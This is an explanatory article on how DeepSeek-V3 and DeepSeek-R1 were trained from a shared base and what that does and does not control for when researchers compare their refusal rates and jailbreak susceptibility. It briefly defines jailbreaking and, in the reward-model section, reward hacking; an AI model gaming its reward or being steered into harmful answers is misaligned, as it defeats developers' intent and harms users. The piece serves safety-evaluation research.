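# DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: what their shared base model does and does not control for in safety comparisons

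## Two models from one base, and what it means to credit a difference to reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V3 is a chat model, which answers a prompt directly. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long passage of working, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (V3-Base), and published the weights of both, so anyone with enough hardware can run them side by side. That has made them a natural choice for researchers studying whether reasoning makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, or easier to jailbreak, that is, to steer with a cleverly worded prompt into an answer it would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually measure safety by the unsafe rate, the share of responses that a judge marks as unsafe. Studies of jailbreaks call this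 the attack success rate.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 began as the same network, and only R1 reasons, so comparing them is a natural way to study how reasoning affects safety. But a difference in safety could also come from the other training DeepSeek gave each model after the base. The two had different example answers, reward models, and safety training, and some material passed between them during training. How much of a measured difference is due to reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means and on what else changed along with it.

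### The models and how DeepSeek made them

DeepSeek made both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, a model pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with no training in following instructions. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December 2024, and DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January 2025. Alongside R1, the company released R1-Zero, which it also made from V3-Base, using only reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with no example answers to imitate. It has since released newer versions with dates in their names, such as V3-0324 and R1-0528. Here, V3 and R1 without a date mean the first releases.

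*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that both rounds of supervised training behind R1 started from V3-Base. R1 and V3 therefore share a base model, but R1 was not made by adding reasoning to V3's weights.

Post-training covers everything a developer does to turn a base model into a usable assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows why it is needed by comparing how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base, writes two sentences and stops. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers written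 by people or by a model. A common way to get good examples from a model is rejection sampling, which means generating several answers to each prompt, checking them, and keeping only those that pass. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For maths and code, a fixed rule can score answers by matching the final number or running the program against tests. No such rule exists for politeness or safety, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.

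For V3, R1 and R1-Zero alike, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives a reward r. GRPO turns that reward into an advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

GRPO then shifts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how far one update can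 push an answer's probability and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. The older method, PPO, typically needs another network of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

R1-Zero is close to a pure case of reasoning training. Guo and colleagues ran GRPO on V3-Base for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. They rewarded only correct final answers and working placed between the proper tags, so nothing in the reward concerned harm. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

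### What the pair holds fixed

V3 and R1 start with much in common. Each feature they share rules out an alternative explanation for a safety difference, one that would complicate a comparison between R1 and, say, another company's chat model.

| Shared feature | In both models | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token | One model is bigger or has a different design |
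| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, with a cutoff of July 2024 | One model has read more about weapons, drugs or hacking |
| Tokenizer | The same scheme for cutting text into tokens | A jailbreak made of odd spellings or symbols reaches the two networks in different pieces |
| Starting weights | V3-Base | Two pretraining runs happened to end in different places |
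| Developer | DeepSeek | The companies work under different laws or have different ideas of what to refuse |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | GRPO | One optimiser pushes harder, or drifts more, than the other |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network.

Of these rows, the pretraining text and the starting weights probably matter most. A model cannot give a recipe it never learned, so when two models from different companies differ in their unsafe rates, some of the difference may come from gaps in one model's knowledge. A common base removes most of that worry, but not all of it, because the two models' abilities diverge after the shared starting point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Guo and colleagues measured 59.1% for V3 and 71.5% for R1. They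 also warn that stronger reasoning lets R1 produce more workable dangerous plans. A judge who scores harm by how detailed and usable an answer is may therefore rate R1 as less safe because it is more capable, even where V3 was just as likely to comply.

The match in the algorithm row controls for less than it might seem to, because GRPO reinforces whatever the scorer rewards. With a maths checker it improves maths, and with a safety reward model it should reduce unsafe answers, so two models trained with identical GRPO code can develop opposite habits.

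Lambert's example suggests that a base model continues text and does not consistently decline requests. Most of a model's refusal behaviour comes from post-training, which V3 and R1 do not share. Their common base is therefore a strong control in a study of knowledge but a weaker one in a study of refusal.

DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and they accept that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. Some of these answers were presumably refusals, since OpenAI's models refuse some requests and people post the results. If so, V3-Base had seen examples of an assistant refusing requests before DeepSeek gave it any safety training. Both V3 and R1 inherit this exposure, so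 it cannot by itself explain a difference between them, though it does make it harder to tell where either model's refusals came from.

The same pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with what Guo and colleagues say was a significant volume of worked reasoning. V3 was therefore trained on examples of reasoning, though by default it does not write a long trace before it answers.

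The differences between the two models are also less well documented than their shared features. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, finds DeepSeek clear enough about how models such as V3 helped generate training data for R1. But it gives the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired its data more broadly, partly because DeepSeek has not fully explained where R1's data came from. An outsider can list the shared features with some confidence, but a list of the differences is bound to be incomplete.

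### Three things "reasoning" can mean

Someone who says that reasoning made R1 less safe could have any of three causes in mind, and they call for different remedies.

One possible cause is answer-time reasoning, in which the model writes a trace for the prompt at hand with its weights unchanged. This could plausibly make the model safer or less safe. While writing a trace, the model may work out that a role-play is a cover for a harmful request, but it may also assemble a justification for going along or plan the harmful answer in more detail. If answer-time reasoning is the cause, switching the trace off should immediately change the unsafe rate, and a developer could act on that without retraining the model.

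DeepSeek's recent models make the experiment simple. Its V4 models, which DeepSeek (2026) previewed in April, have a thinking and a non-thinking mode, and the model card for V4-Pro lists three levels of effort for the same model, from no trace to the longest. R1 came with no such switch, but an evaluator can imitate one by closing the trace before the model has written anything in it. DeepSeek left the trace out of its example answers to trivial messages such as "hello", so answering without one is not entirely new to R1. However, a request for help with a crime is very different from those messages, and R1 may behave oddly when it answers one without a trace.

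Reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches long reasoning, changes the weights, so its effects can persist when the trace is off. Thousands of updates that reward solving whatever problem is in the prompt might weaken the model's tendency to decline. They might also make the model better at recognizing what a prompt is meant to elicit, which could help it detect a trick. If reasoning training causes a safety problem, the developer has to change the training.

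The remaining possible cause is everything else DeepSeek did to R1, including the example answers for chat and writing, the reward models, and the prompts and labels for teaching refusal. None of this is necessarily connected to reasoning. If DeepSeek had given R1 less safety data than V3, R1 would probably have been less safe even if reasoning had no effect on safety, and the remedy would be more safety data.

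Capability scores give some idea of how much this last cause can matter. Guo and colleagues compared the descendants of V3-Base and framed the comparison as one of different post-training techniques, which is more careful than many later uses of the pair. On AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2%, R1-Zero 77.9% and R1 79.8%. R1-Zero, which had only reasoning training, already showed nearly all of R1's lead over V3, so it seems fair to credit that lead to reasoning. The pattern is quite different on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers when the requests are open-ended. V3 won 70.0% of the time, R1-Zero 24.7% and R1 87.6%.

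R1's 17.6-point lead over V3 on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday answers, is hard to credit to reasoning alone, because R1-Zero, which had only reasoning training, scored far below V3. The scores of R1's intermediate checkpoints also suggest that other training contributed. In the last stage of R1's training, when DeepSeek added rewards for general helpfulness and safety, the AlpacaEval score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% while the AIME score moved by less than two points. Most of the visible gain therefore came with this other post-training, though some of it may still depend on the model having a reasoning trace to work with.

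Refusal seems more like what AlpacaEval tests than what AIME tests. A checker can't verify a refusal the way it can verify a numerical answer, and what counts as a good refusal depends on the developer's preferences. So there is some reason to expect that the rest of R1's post-training matters a lot for its safety, though capability scores can't show whether it does.

### Splitting the gap

A little notation helps to keep these causes apart. Let U(weights, mode) be the unsafe rate of a model with given weights in a given mode, on some fixed set of prompts. R1 can run in two modes, thinking and not thinking. V3 has only its ordinary mode, so U(V3) will do. Then:

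U(R1, thinking) − U(V3) = [U(R1, thinking) − U(R1, not thinking)] + [U(R1, not thinking) − U(V3)]

The equation holds for any numbers, because the right-hand side subtracts U(R1, not thinking) and adds it back. It is useful because it separates two differences. The bracket with R1 on both sides, the answer-time term, compares the same weights with and without a trace. The other bracket, the weights term, compares two sets of weights with no trace on either side. The weights term includes the effects of reasoning training and of everything else DeepSeek did differently for the two models after V3-Base.

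Suppose, with invented numbers, that V3 gives unsafe responses to 20% of a set of prompts, R1 with its trace to 50%, and R1 without its trace to 40%. The whole gap is 30 points, of which the answer-time term is 50 − 40 = 10 points and the weights term is 40 − 20 = 20 points. The claim that reasoning raises the unsafe rate by 30 points would be right only if reasoning training accounted for all 20 points of the weights term. These three measurements can't show whether it did. Reasoning training might account for all 20 points, or for none of them if thinner safety data caused them all. It might even account for more than 20, for example if it added 35 points and better safety data removed 15.

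A null result is ambiguous for the same reason. If R1 and V3 had the same unsafe rate, reasoning might have no effect on safety, or it might have a large effect that extra safety training cancelled.

Dividing the weights term would require another model, one with all of R1's post-training except the part that teaches long reasoning. More prompts or a better judge would not help. DeepSeek has not released such a model. R1-Zero is nearly the reverse, since it has the reasoning training and lacks the rest. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, V3-Base scored 58.6%, R1-Zero 46.6%, V3 86.1% and R1 83.3%. Because R1-Zero has had no safety training and follows instructions worse than its own base, it would probably do badly on many safety tests. A bad result would be little evidence of what reasoning training does to a model that has learned to refuse.

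The answer-time term measures only how a trace affects R1, and a trace could affect V3 differently. V3 can write out its reasoning when prompted (DeepSeek had it do so for some of R1's training examples), so one could also measure V3 with and without a trace. If a trace added 10 points to R1's unsafe rate and nothing to V3's, the increase would come from the combination of the trace and R1's training, and could not be attributed to either alone.

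### Two assumptions behind a clean comparison

The equation is always true. Reading its terms as effects of one cause or another takes two further assumptions.

The first assumption is that neither model influenced the other's training. In a drug trial, patients in the control group must not take the drug, or the trial will tend to understate its effect. Similarly, if R1 trained on answers that V3 wrote, it will have copied some of V3's habits, perhaps including when and how V3 refuses. If V3 trained on the output of a reasoning model, it has had some reasoning training itself and is no longer a proper control. Either way, the two models become more alike, and the measured gap is probably smaller than it would be if they had been trained independently. For V3 and R1, this assumption fails in both directions. R1's training reused part of V3's supervised data, and V3 learned partly from the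 output of an R1-series model. How much this affects refusal in particular remains an open question.

The other assumption is that both models are measured alike, with the same prompts, the same judge, the same part of each response scored, and the same external filter or none. Even these identical conditions may not make it fair to compare a chat model with a reasoning model, because the same treatment can suit one and hamper the other.

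Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, is a good example. Evaluators often set it to zero so that others can repeat their results. But DeepSeek recommends 0.6 in R1's model card and warns of endless repetition or incoherent text outside the range from 0.5 to 0.7. Guo and colleagues also found that long-output reasoning models repeated themselves more when they always chose the most likely token, as they do at temperature zero. Running both models at zero may therefore impair R1, while giving each model its recommended setting introduces another difference between them. Neither choice is clearly right, so it is probably sensible to try both and see whether the gap between the models changes.

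The system prompt raises the same problem. It is a standing instruction that a service's operator places before the user's message, and it is a natural place to tell the model to refuse harmful requests. R1's model card advises against using a system prompt and recommends putting every instruction in the user's prompt. According to the model card that NVIDIA hosts, that restriction no longer applies to R1-0528, so a study that moves from R1 to R1-0528 may change the set-up along with the model. Worked examples in the prompt can also affect a comparison, since Guo and colleagues report that they consistently make R1 perform worse. The limit on output length matters too. DeepSeek allowed R1 up to 32,768 tokens in its own tests. Under a much lower limit, R1 may run out of tokens partway through its reasoning trace and never reach an answer, and a judge who sees no answer may well record the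 response as safe.

Such errors are especially harmful to the decomposition because U(R1, not thinking) appears in both terms with opposite signs. Suppose closing the trace early makes R1 produce garbled text on some prompts, and the judge marks that text as safe. The measured value of U(R1, not thinking) is then too low, which makes the answer-time term too large and the weights term too small by the same amount. The total gap does not change, so no one could detect the mistake from the total.

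Finally, the evaluator has to know which model gave the answers. At its launch, R1 was available through DeepSeek's online service as "deepseek-reasoner". By April 2026, both that name and "deepseek-chat" led to a V4 model, and DeepSeek had scheduled both names for retirement that July. A study that gives only the service name and no date may therefore not be about V3 and R1. It is safer to test the original weights, since a downloaded copy does not change.

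## Supervised data and rejection sampling in the two pipelines

V3 and R1 diverged when DeepSeek began to fine-tune V3-Base on example answers. If the two models refuse differently, the difference could plausibly start here, because a model trained to imitate examples tends to refuse the kinds of requests that are refused in them. The supervised data also links the two models, since each was trained partly on text generated by the other or by a close relative of the other. DeepSeek has explained how it built both sets of examples but has not published either in full.

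### How DeepSeek built V3's examples

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3's supervised dataset has 1.5 million examples. DeepSeek produced them in two ways, depending on whether the prompt required reasoning.

DeepSeek already had an internal R1 model that answered mathematics, competition programming and logic problems accurately. But its answers showed overthinking, were badly formatted and were too long for a chat model to imitate. DeepSeek therefore trained an intermediate model for each domain, which it calls an expert model. These models are unrelated to the experts in V3's mixture-of-experts design.

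1. DeepSeek turned each problem into two training examples. One paired the problem with its original, ordinary response. The other paired it with the internal R1's response and added a system prompt asking for reflection and verification.
2. The expert model learned from both kinds of example and then went through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. By the end it mixed the two styles, and it reflected and checked its work even when no system prompt asked for this.
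3. The expert model answered the problems, and DeepSeek used rejection sampling to choose the answers on which V3 would train. The aim was to keep R1's accuracy in answers that were concise.

DeepSeek does not give the exact test it applied in the last step, so outsiders can't tell how it traded accuracy against length.

For non-reasoning data such as creative writing, role-play and simple questions, DeepSeek-V2.5, the company's previous chat model, wrote the answers, and human annotators checked their accuracy. DeepSeek does not mention harmful requests in describing either this data or the reasoning data. If V3's supervised set included refusals, V2.5 probably wrote them, since refusals fit much better among chat answers than among maths solutions. V3 would then have started by imitating an older model's refusals. This is an inference, because DeepSeek does not say who wrote V3's safety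 examples or how many there were.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set for two epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, fell from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

### How DeepSeek built R1's examples

R1's training had two supervised stages, with a stage of reinforcement learning between them. DeepSeek calls the first the cold start. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gathered thousands of reasoning prompts and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers and threw out those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. It then prompted V3 to tidy the reasoning, translate it into the language of the question and write a clear summary. Human annotators also rewrote some reasoning traces in a conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples to follow in rewriting more,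 and people checked the output.

Lambert puts the size of this first set at more than 100,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek consistently writes of "thousands". DeepSeek is the better authority on its own data, though it hasn't given an exact count. The exact make-up of the set is also unknown, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, a broad study of R1's reasoning traces.

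The rewriting matters to anyone who reads R1's traces for signs of how it handles harmful requests. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek wanted this because users find such traces more engaging, but it cautions that the vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. If a trace sounds like a person hesitating over a dangerous question, some of that tone may therefore come from how DeepSeek chose to rewrite traces on maths problems.

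After the cold start, DeepSeek ran GRPO on mathematics, code, science and logic problems with clear solutions, adding a reward for keeping the trace in one language. The resulting checkpoint, which DeepSeek calls Dev2, supplied most of the data for the second supervised stage. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, using V3 to compare a response with a reference answer where no rule could check it. DeepSeek also dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

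About 200,000 further examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's supervised set for these and added some software engineering examples, such as program repair. For some prompts it used V3 to generate a reasoning trace before the answer, and annotators checked the result.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set. The main settings compare as follows.

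| | V3 | R1, second supervised stage |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.5 million | 804,745 |
| Source of reasoning answers | Expert models trained partly on an internal R1's answers | Dev2, the checkpoint from R1's first reinforcement learning stage |
| What rejection sampling favoured | Accurate, concise answers | Correct answers with readable traces |
| Source of other answers | V2.5, with human checks | Parts of V3's set and new material, with some traces by V3 |
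| Epochs | 2 | 2–3 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ falling to 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ falling to 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Number of safety examples | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

R1's learning rate schedule ends at the rate where V3's begins, so every update in R1's supervised training used a rate at least as high as V3's highest. Both schedules follow a cosine curve, whose average is the midpoint between its two ends. R1's average rate is therefore 27.5 × 10⁻⁶, about nine times V3's 3 × 10⁻⁶. With 128 examples in a batch, one pass through R1's data takes about 6,300 updates, so the two to three passes took between 12,600 and 18,900. DeepSeek does not give V3's batch size, so the number of updates in V3's supervised training can't be calculated.

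R1's weights therefore probably moved further from V3-Base during supervised training than V3's did. The effect on refusals is hard to predict. Larger updates would overwrite more of whatever V3-Base had learned from web pages about refusing, but they would also make R1 learn more from its own safety examples. With few such examples in the data, the overwriting might have the larger effect. DeepSeek hasn't published a test of this.

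### What rejection sampling passes on

Rejection sampling sounds like quality control, but it also determines which habits a new model inherits. Let π(y) be the probability that the generating model writes answer y to some prompt, and let P be the probability that its answer passes the filter. Among the answers that DeepSeek keeps, y then appears with probability

π(y) / P if y passes, and 0 if it does not.

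The filter removes failed answers but doesn't change the relative frequencies of those that pass. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a maths problem and six are correct. If three of those six open by restating what the user wants, half of the training examples for that problem will open that way, even though nobody chose the habit.

A response that declines to solve a maths problem has no correct final answer, so it fails a correctness check. R1's reasoning examples must therefore contain almost no refusals, however often Dev2 declined a prompt. V3's reasoning examples probably contain almost none either, because DeepSeek also selected those for accuracy.

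Hundreds of thousands of examples of answering every prompt may have helped teach R1 to answer harmful ones, but this is an inference. One reason to doubt it is that maths problems look very little like requests for help with a crime, and a large model can learn to treat the two differently. V3 also trained on many prompts that it had no reason to refuse. If the reasoning examples hurt R1's refusals more than V3's, the cause would more likely be their share of the training, or the long traces in them, than the absence of refusals.

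The long traces could also affect refusals in a separate way. V3 learned to begin its answer straight away, so it can refuse in its first few words. Most of R1's training examples begin with a trace, and the trace begins by taking up the task. In one example that DeepSeek prints, the request is for a poem with a set last line, and the trace opens, "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem". If R1 opens its trace in a similar way on a harmful request, it has taken the request on before considering whether it should. It can still reconsider in the rest of the trace, so the format might make refusals later or rarer, or better reasoned. The training data alone isn't enough to tell which.

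R1's data is also nearly all single-turn, with one prompt and one response. DeepSeek warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. By extension, it may leave R1 with little practice at refusing a request that a user builds up over several messages. DeepSeek doesn't report what share of V3's data is single-turn.

### The restart from V3-Base

DeepSeek started the second supervised stage from V3-Base, not from Dev2's weights. *DeepSeek-R1* states in its appendix that both supervised stages fine-tuned V3-Base, and the paper's first version also describes retraining V3-Base on the new data. Marjanović and colleagues read the procedure the same way and point out the restart.

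Other accounts differ. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says DeepSeek applied the second round of supervised training to the checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the whole recipe as a chain and does not mention a restart. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, more accurately describes repeated supervised training and reinforcement learning on V3-Base.

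The confusion is understandable. In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write only that they applied rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning "once more". They also call the intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, which sound like successive states of one model. The appendix is the account to follow because it comes from the people who ran the training and addresses the point directly.

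R1's weights come from training V3-Base on the 805,000 examples, followed by a last stage of reinforcement learning. The cold start and the first reinforcement learning stage were not part of this training and affected R1 only through the text that Dev2 generated and DeepSeek kept.

The first reinforcement learning stage can't have directly weakened R1's refusals by wearing away its safety training, which is a common worry about long reinforcement learning on maths and code. DeepSeek threw away the weights from that stage, and it describes no earlier safety training that could have worn away. Any side effects on Dev2 could reach R1 only if they showed in Dev2's answers to reasoning problems.

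That leaves two ways reasoning training could have changed R1's weights. One is imitation of the 600,000 traces, and the other is the reasoning part of the last reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded correct answers alongside safe ones. A researcher who wanted to reproduce R1's safety behaviour would do better to study these than R1-Zero's thousands of steps. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from other companies on the 805,000 examples, so researchers can study imitation on its own.

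### How much of R1's data could concern safety

DeepSeek reports the number of examples and their average length for each domain in R1's second supervised set. Multiplying the two gives the number of tokens in each domain.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens (millions) | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094.2 | 2,408.9 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
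| Code | 211,129 | 7,435.7 | 1,569.9 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,928.8 | 49.9 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739.0 | 28.5 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,419.8 | 252.5 | 22.1% | 5.9% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355.3 | 4,309.7 | 100% | 100% |

General examples make up more than a fifth of the examples in the set but only about 6% of the tokens, because a typical maths example is over four times as long. An average batch of 128 would include about 28 general examples, containing about 40,000 of the batch's 685,000 tokens.

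The general examples' share of the training loss depends on how DeepSeek averaged it, which DeepSeek does not report. They supply about 6% of the total if every token in a batch counts equally, and 22% if DeepSeek averaged within each example first. The 6% figure may understate their influence, since long solutions contain many tokens that the model already predicts well, and these tokens barely change the model's weights.

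Any safety examples are probably in the general share. DeepSeek does not say how many there are, and the kinds of general data it names do not include safety. If, for illustration, one general example in ten were about safety, the set would contain about 17,800 safety examples, or 2.2% of its examples and 0.6% of its tokens. Refusals tend to be short, so the token share could be even lower.

Checkpoint scores published by Guo and colleagues offer some evidence that a small share of the data can still have a large effect. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, V3-Base scored 58.6%. Dev1, which is V3-Base after the cold start alone, scored 71.7%, a gain of 13 points from a few thousand reasoning examples. The reinforcement learning that followed added only 0.3 points, and the second supervised stage, which produced Dev3, brought the score to 78.1%. If so few examples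 can change how a model follows instructions, a few thousand well-chosen refusals could probably change how it treats harmful requests.

Between Dev2 and Dev3, scores rose from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing, and from 55.8% to 62.1% on AlpacaEval. Guo and colleagues credit these gains to the non-reasoning and software engineering data. They give no safety scores for the intermediate checkpoints, and DeepSeek did not release them. It is therefore unclear whether R1 had learned to refuse by the end of supervised training or learned this mainly in the reinforcement learning that followed.

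A comparison with V3 is harder because DeepSeek gives no breakdown of V3's 1.5 million examples. V3's reasoning answers were shorter, so general answers may well have made up a larger share of its tokens. If R1's mix of examples stayed the same but every reasoning example were cut to 1,500 tokens, the general share of tokens would rise from 6% to 21%. This is only a rough guide because V3's general answers, which did not need traces, were probably shorter too. If the loss counts tokens equally, the kind of data that teaches refusal may have made up a considerably larger part of V3's supervised training. That difference in data would favour V3 in a safety comparison even if reasoning itself were harmless.

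Reasoning still seems to have played some part. General data makes up a small share of the tokens because reasoning traces are long, so a developer who adds traces without adding safety data dilutes the safety data. One could call this dilution an effect of reasoning training or of the data mix.

### What each model took from the other

If the published descriptions are right, the internal R1 that helped train V3 cannot have been the released R1, because the released R1 was trained on text from V3. DeepSeek probably trained an early R1-series model first, then V3, then the released R1. It does not say which base model the early model used or whether that model had any safety training.

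V3 drew on that early model only for the reasoning answers in its supervised data, which came through the expert models. DeepSeek says this brought R1's patterns of verification and reflection into V3. R1 drew on V3 in more ways, some of them much more likely than others to affect refusals.

The reused supervised data is the most direct link between the two pipelines. If it included refusals, R1 learned to decline some requests in the same words as V3, and the two should behave more alike on plainly harmful prompts. V2.5 may have written those refusals, since it generated V3's non-reasoning answers. But DeepSeek says only that it reused "portions" of the dataset. If it left out V3's safety examples, R1 may have had fewer refusals to imitate, and the reuse would not have made the two models' safety behavior more similar.

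The traces that V3 wrote for general prompts may matter more, though they tend to receive less attention. A request for help with a scam or a weapon is more like a general chat prompt than a maths problem, so when R1 reasons about one, its closest supervised examples are likely to be traces by V3, which DeepSeek classes as a non-reasoning model. Dev2's traces, which were produced through reinforcement learning, cover very different problems.

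DeepSeek also told V3 how this thinking should go, most importantly that it should begin by understanding the user's whole situation, including unstated needs. This might help with safety, since reasoning about why someone wants a piece of information may reveal a bad reason. It could also do harm by training the model to look for a sympathetic reading of a request and answer on that basis. Annotators verified the accuracy of these outputs, but DeepSeek does not mention checking how the traces handled risk. If R1's traces do lead it to unsafe answers, V3's writing, DeepSeek's instructions and the reinforcement learning that is usually blamed are all possible causes, and no published test separates them.

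V3's other roles seem less important for refusals. It rewrote the cold-start traces, but these affected R1 only indirectly because of the restart. It judged whether some of Dev2's answers were correct by comparing them with a reference answer, so its judgments about harm would have had little influence. Outside the supervised stages, V3 also supplied preference labels for R1's reward models, and it reviews R1's responses in DeepSeek's risk control system.

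### The distillation test

In one experiment, DeepSeek tested how R1-style examples affect a chat model. Starting from V2.5, it trained a baseline on short worked solutions and a second version on data from the expert models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives results on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| | MATH-500 score | MATH-500 average length | LiveCodeBench score | LiveCodeBench average length |
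|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2.5, short solutions | 74.6% | 769 tokens | 31.1% | 718 tokens |
| V2.5, R1-style data | 83.2% | 1,510 tokens | 37.4% | 783 tokens |

On mathematics, the score rose by 8.6 points and the average response nearly doubled in length. DeepSeek had built the expert models partly to keep answers short, so the extra length is an example of a trait that came through despite the filter. On programming, the score rose by 6.3 points while the length grew by only 9%, so the data evidently improved the model's solutions by some means other than making them longer.

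The size of V3's own gain from the R1-style data is unknown, because V3 is a different and much larger model than V2.5 and DeepSeek chose settings for V3 that balanced accuracy against length. But the V2.5 test strongly suggests that the data had some effect on V3. V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, while the best of the other chat models that DeepSeek tested scored 23.3%. DeepSeek credits the R1-style data for much of this strength in mathematics, although a better base model must have helped too.

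### V3 as a control

DeepSeek's label "non-reasoning model" fairly describes how V3 answers, since by default it writes no separate trace, but it is misleading about how V3 learned. V3 had some reasoning training, secondhand and in condensed form, and R1 had much more. Comparing the two is therefore closer to comparing different amounts of reasoning training than to comparing a model that had it with one that did not.

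A simple model gives an idea of how much this could shrink the measured gap. Let E be the change in the unsafe rate that R1's full reasoning training causes, and let d be V3's dose as a fraction of R1's. If the effect grows in proportion to the dose, V3 has already undergone a change of d × E, and reasoning training contributes only

E − dE = (1 − d)E

to the weights term, the part of the gap that remains when R1 answers without a trace. With E at 20 points and d at one quarter, for instance, the contribution would be 15 points. The shrinkage is the same if reasoning training makes models safer, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit.

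The value of d is unknown, and there may not be a single value. V3's examples were shorter than R1's and had passed through the expert models, so they may have taught something different in kind. If short self-checks help a model notice a harmful request, while long traces let it reason its way into answering, V3's reasoning data might, for example, have lowered its unsafe rate by 5 points while R1's raised it by 20. Reasoning training would then contribute 25 points to the gap, 5 more than its effect on R1. Such opposite effects seem less likely than simple dilution, but the published evidence does not rule them out.

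R1's reuse of V3's supervised data affects a different part of the safety gap between the models. To the extent that R1 reused V3's refusals, the models differ less in their ordinary chat training, and any remaining gap is a little easier to attribute to reasoning. DeepSeek does not say which parts of the data it reused, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument in either direction.

V3's reasoning data can't distort the answer-time term, which compares R1 with and without its trace, because that term doesn't involve V3's score. The term does depend on what R1 learned to write in its traces, and for chat prompts, some of that came from V3.

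DeepSeek's distillation test provided a cleaner control. As far as DeepSeek describes them, its two versions of V2.5 had the same starting point and differed only in their reasoning data. Running both on harmful prompts would have shown whether R1-style examples alone change how often a chat model refuses, but DeepSeek published only their mathematics and programming scores.

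## Reward models and safety data

V3 and R1 both went through reinforcement learning after supervised training. Whatever they learned about refusing at this stage came mostly from reward models, which DeepSeek built differently for each.

### What DeepSeek rewarded in V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek trained V3's reward model from V3's own supervised checkpoints. For questions with a known free-form answer, the reward model checked whether V3's response matched that answer. For questions with no definite answer, such as creative writing prompts, it scored the response using only the question and the response itself. Harmful requests were presumably scored this second way, since they rarely have a reference answer.

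DeepSeek trained this reward model on examples that included both a preference and the reasoning behind it. The reasoning was meant to make the scores more reliable and to reduce reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without giving the answers its developer wanted. It might also help against jailbreaks, though DeepSeek reports no test of this. For example, if a prompt uses a story about a chemist to request a harmful recipe, a reward model that first works out what the prompt is asking for might be more likely to give the recipe a low score.

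For broader questions, DeepSeek also used constitutional AI, a method that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model judges answers against written principles, and its judgments replace human labels. DeepSeek had V3 judge answers several times and used the votes as feedback to train V3 itself. DeepSeek reports that this significantly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, and that adding principles moves the model toward what they describe.

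Anthropic developed constitutional AI to make models less harmful, but the method works equally well with principles about tone or clarity. DeepSeek does not publish the principles it used for V3, and the gains it reports are in subjective quality. Its use of constitutional AI is therefore only weak evidence that V3's reinforcement learning rewarded refusals.

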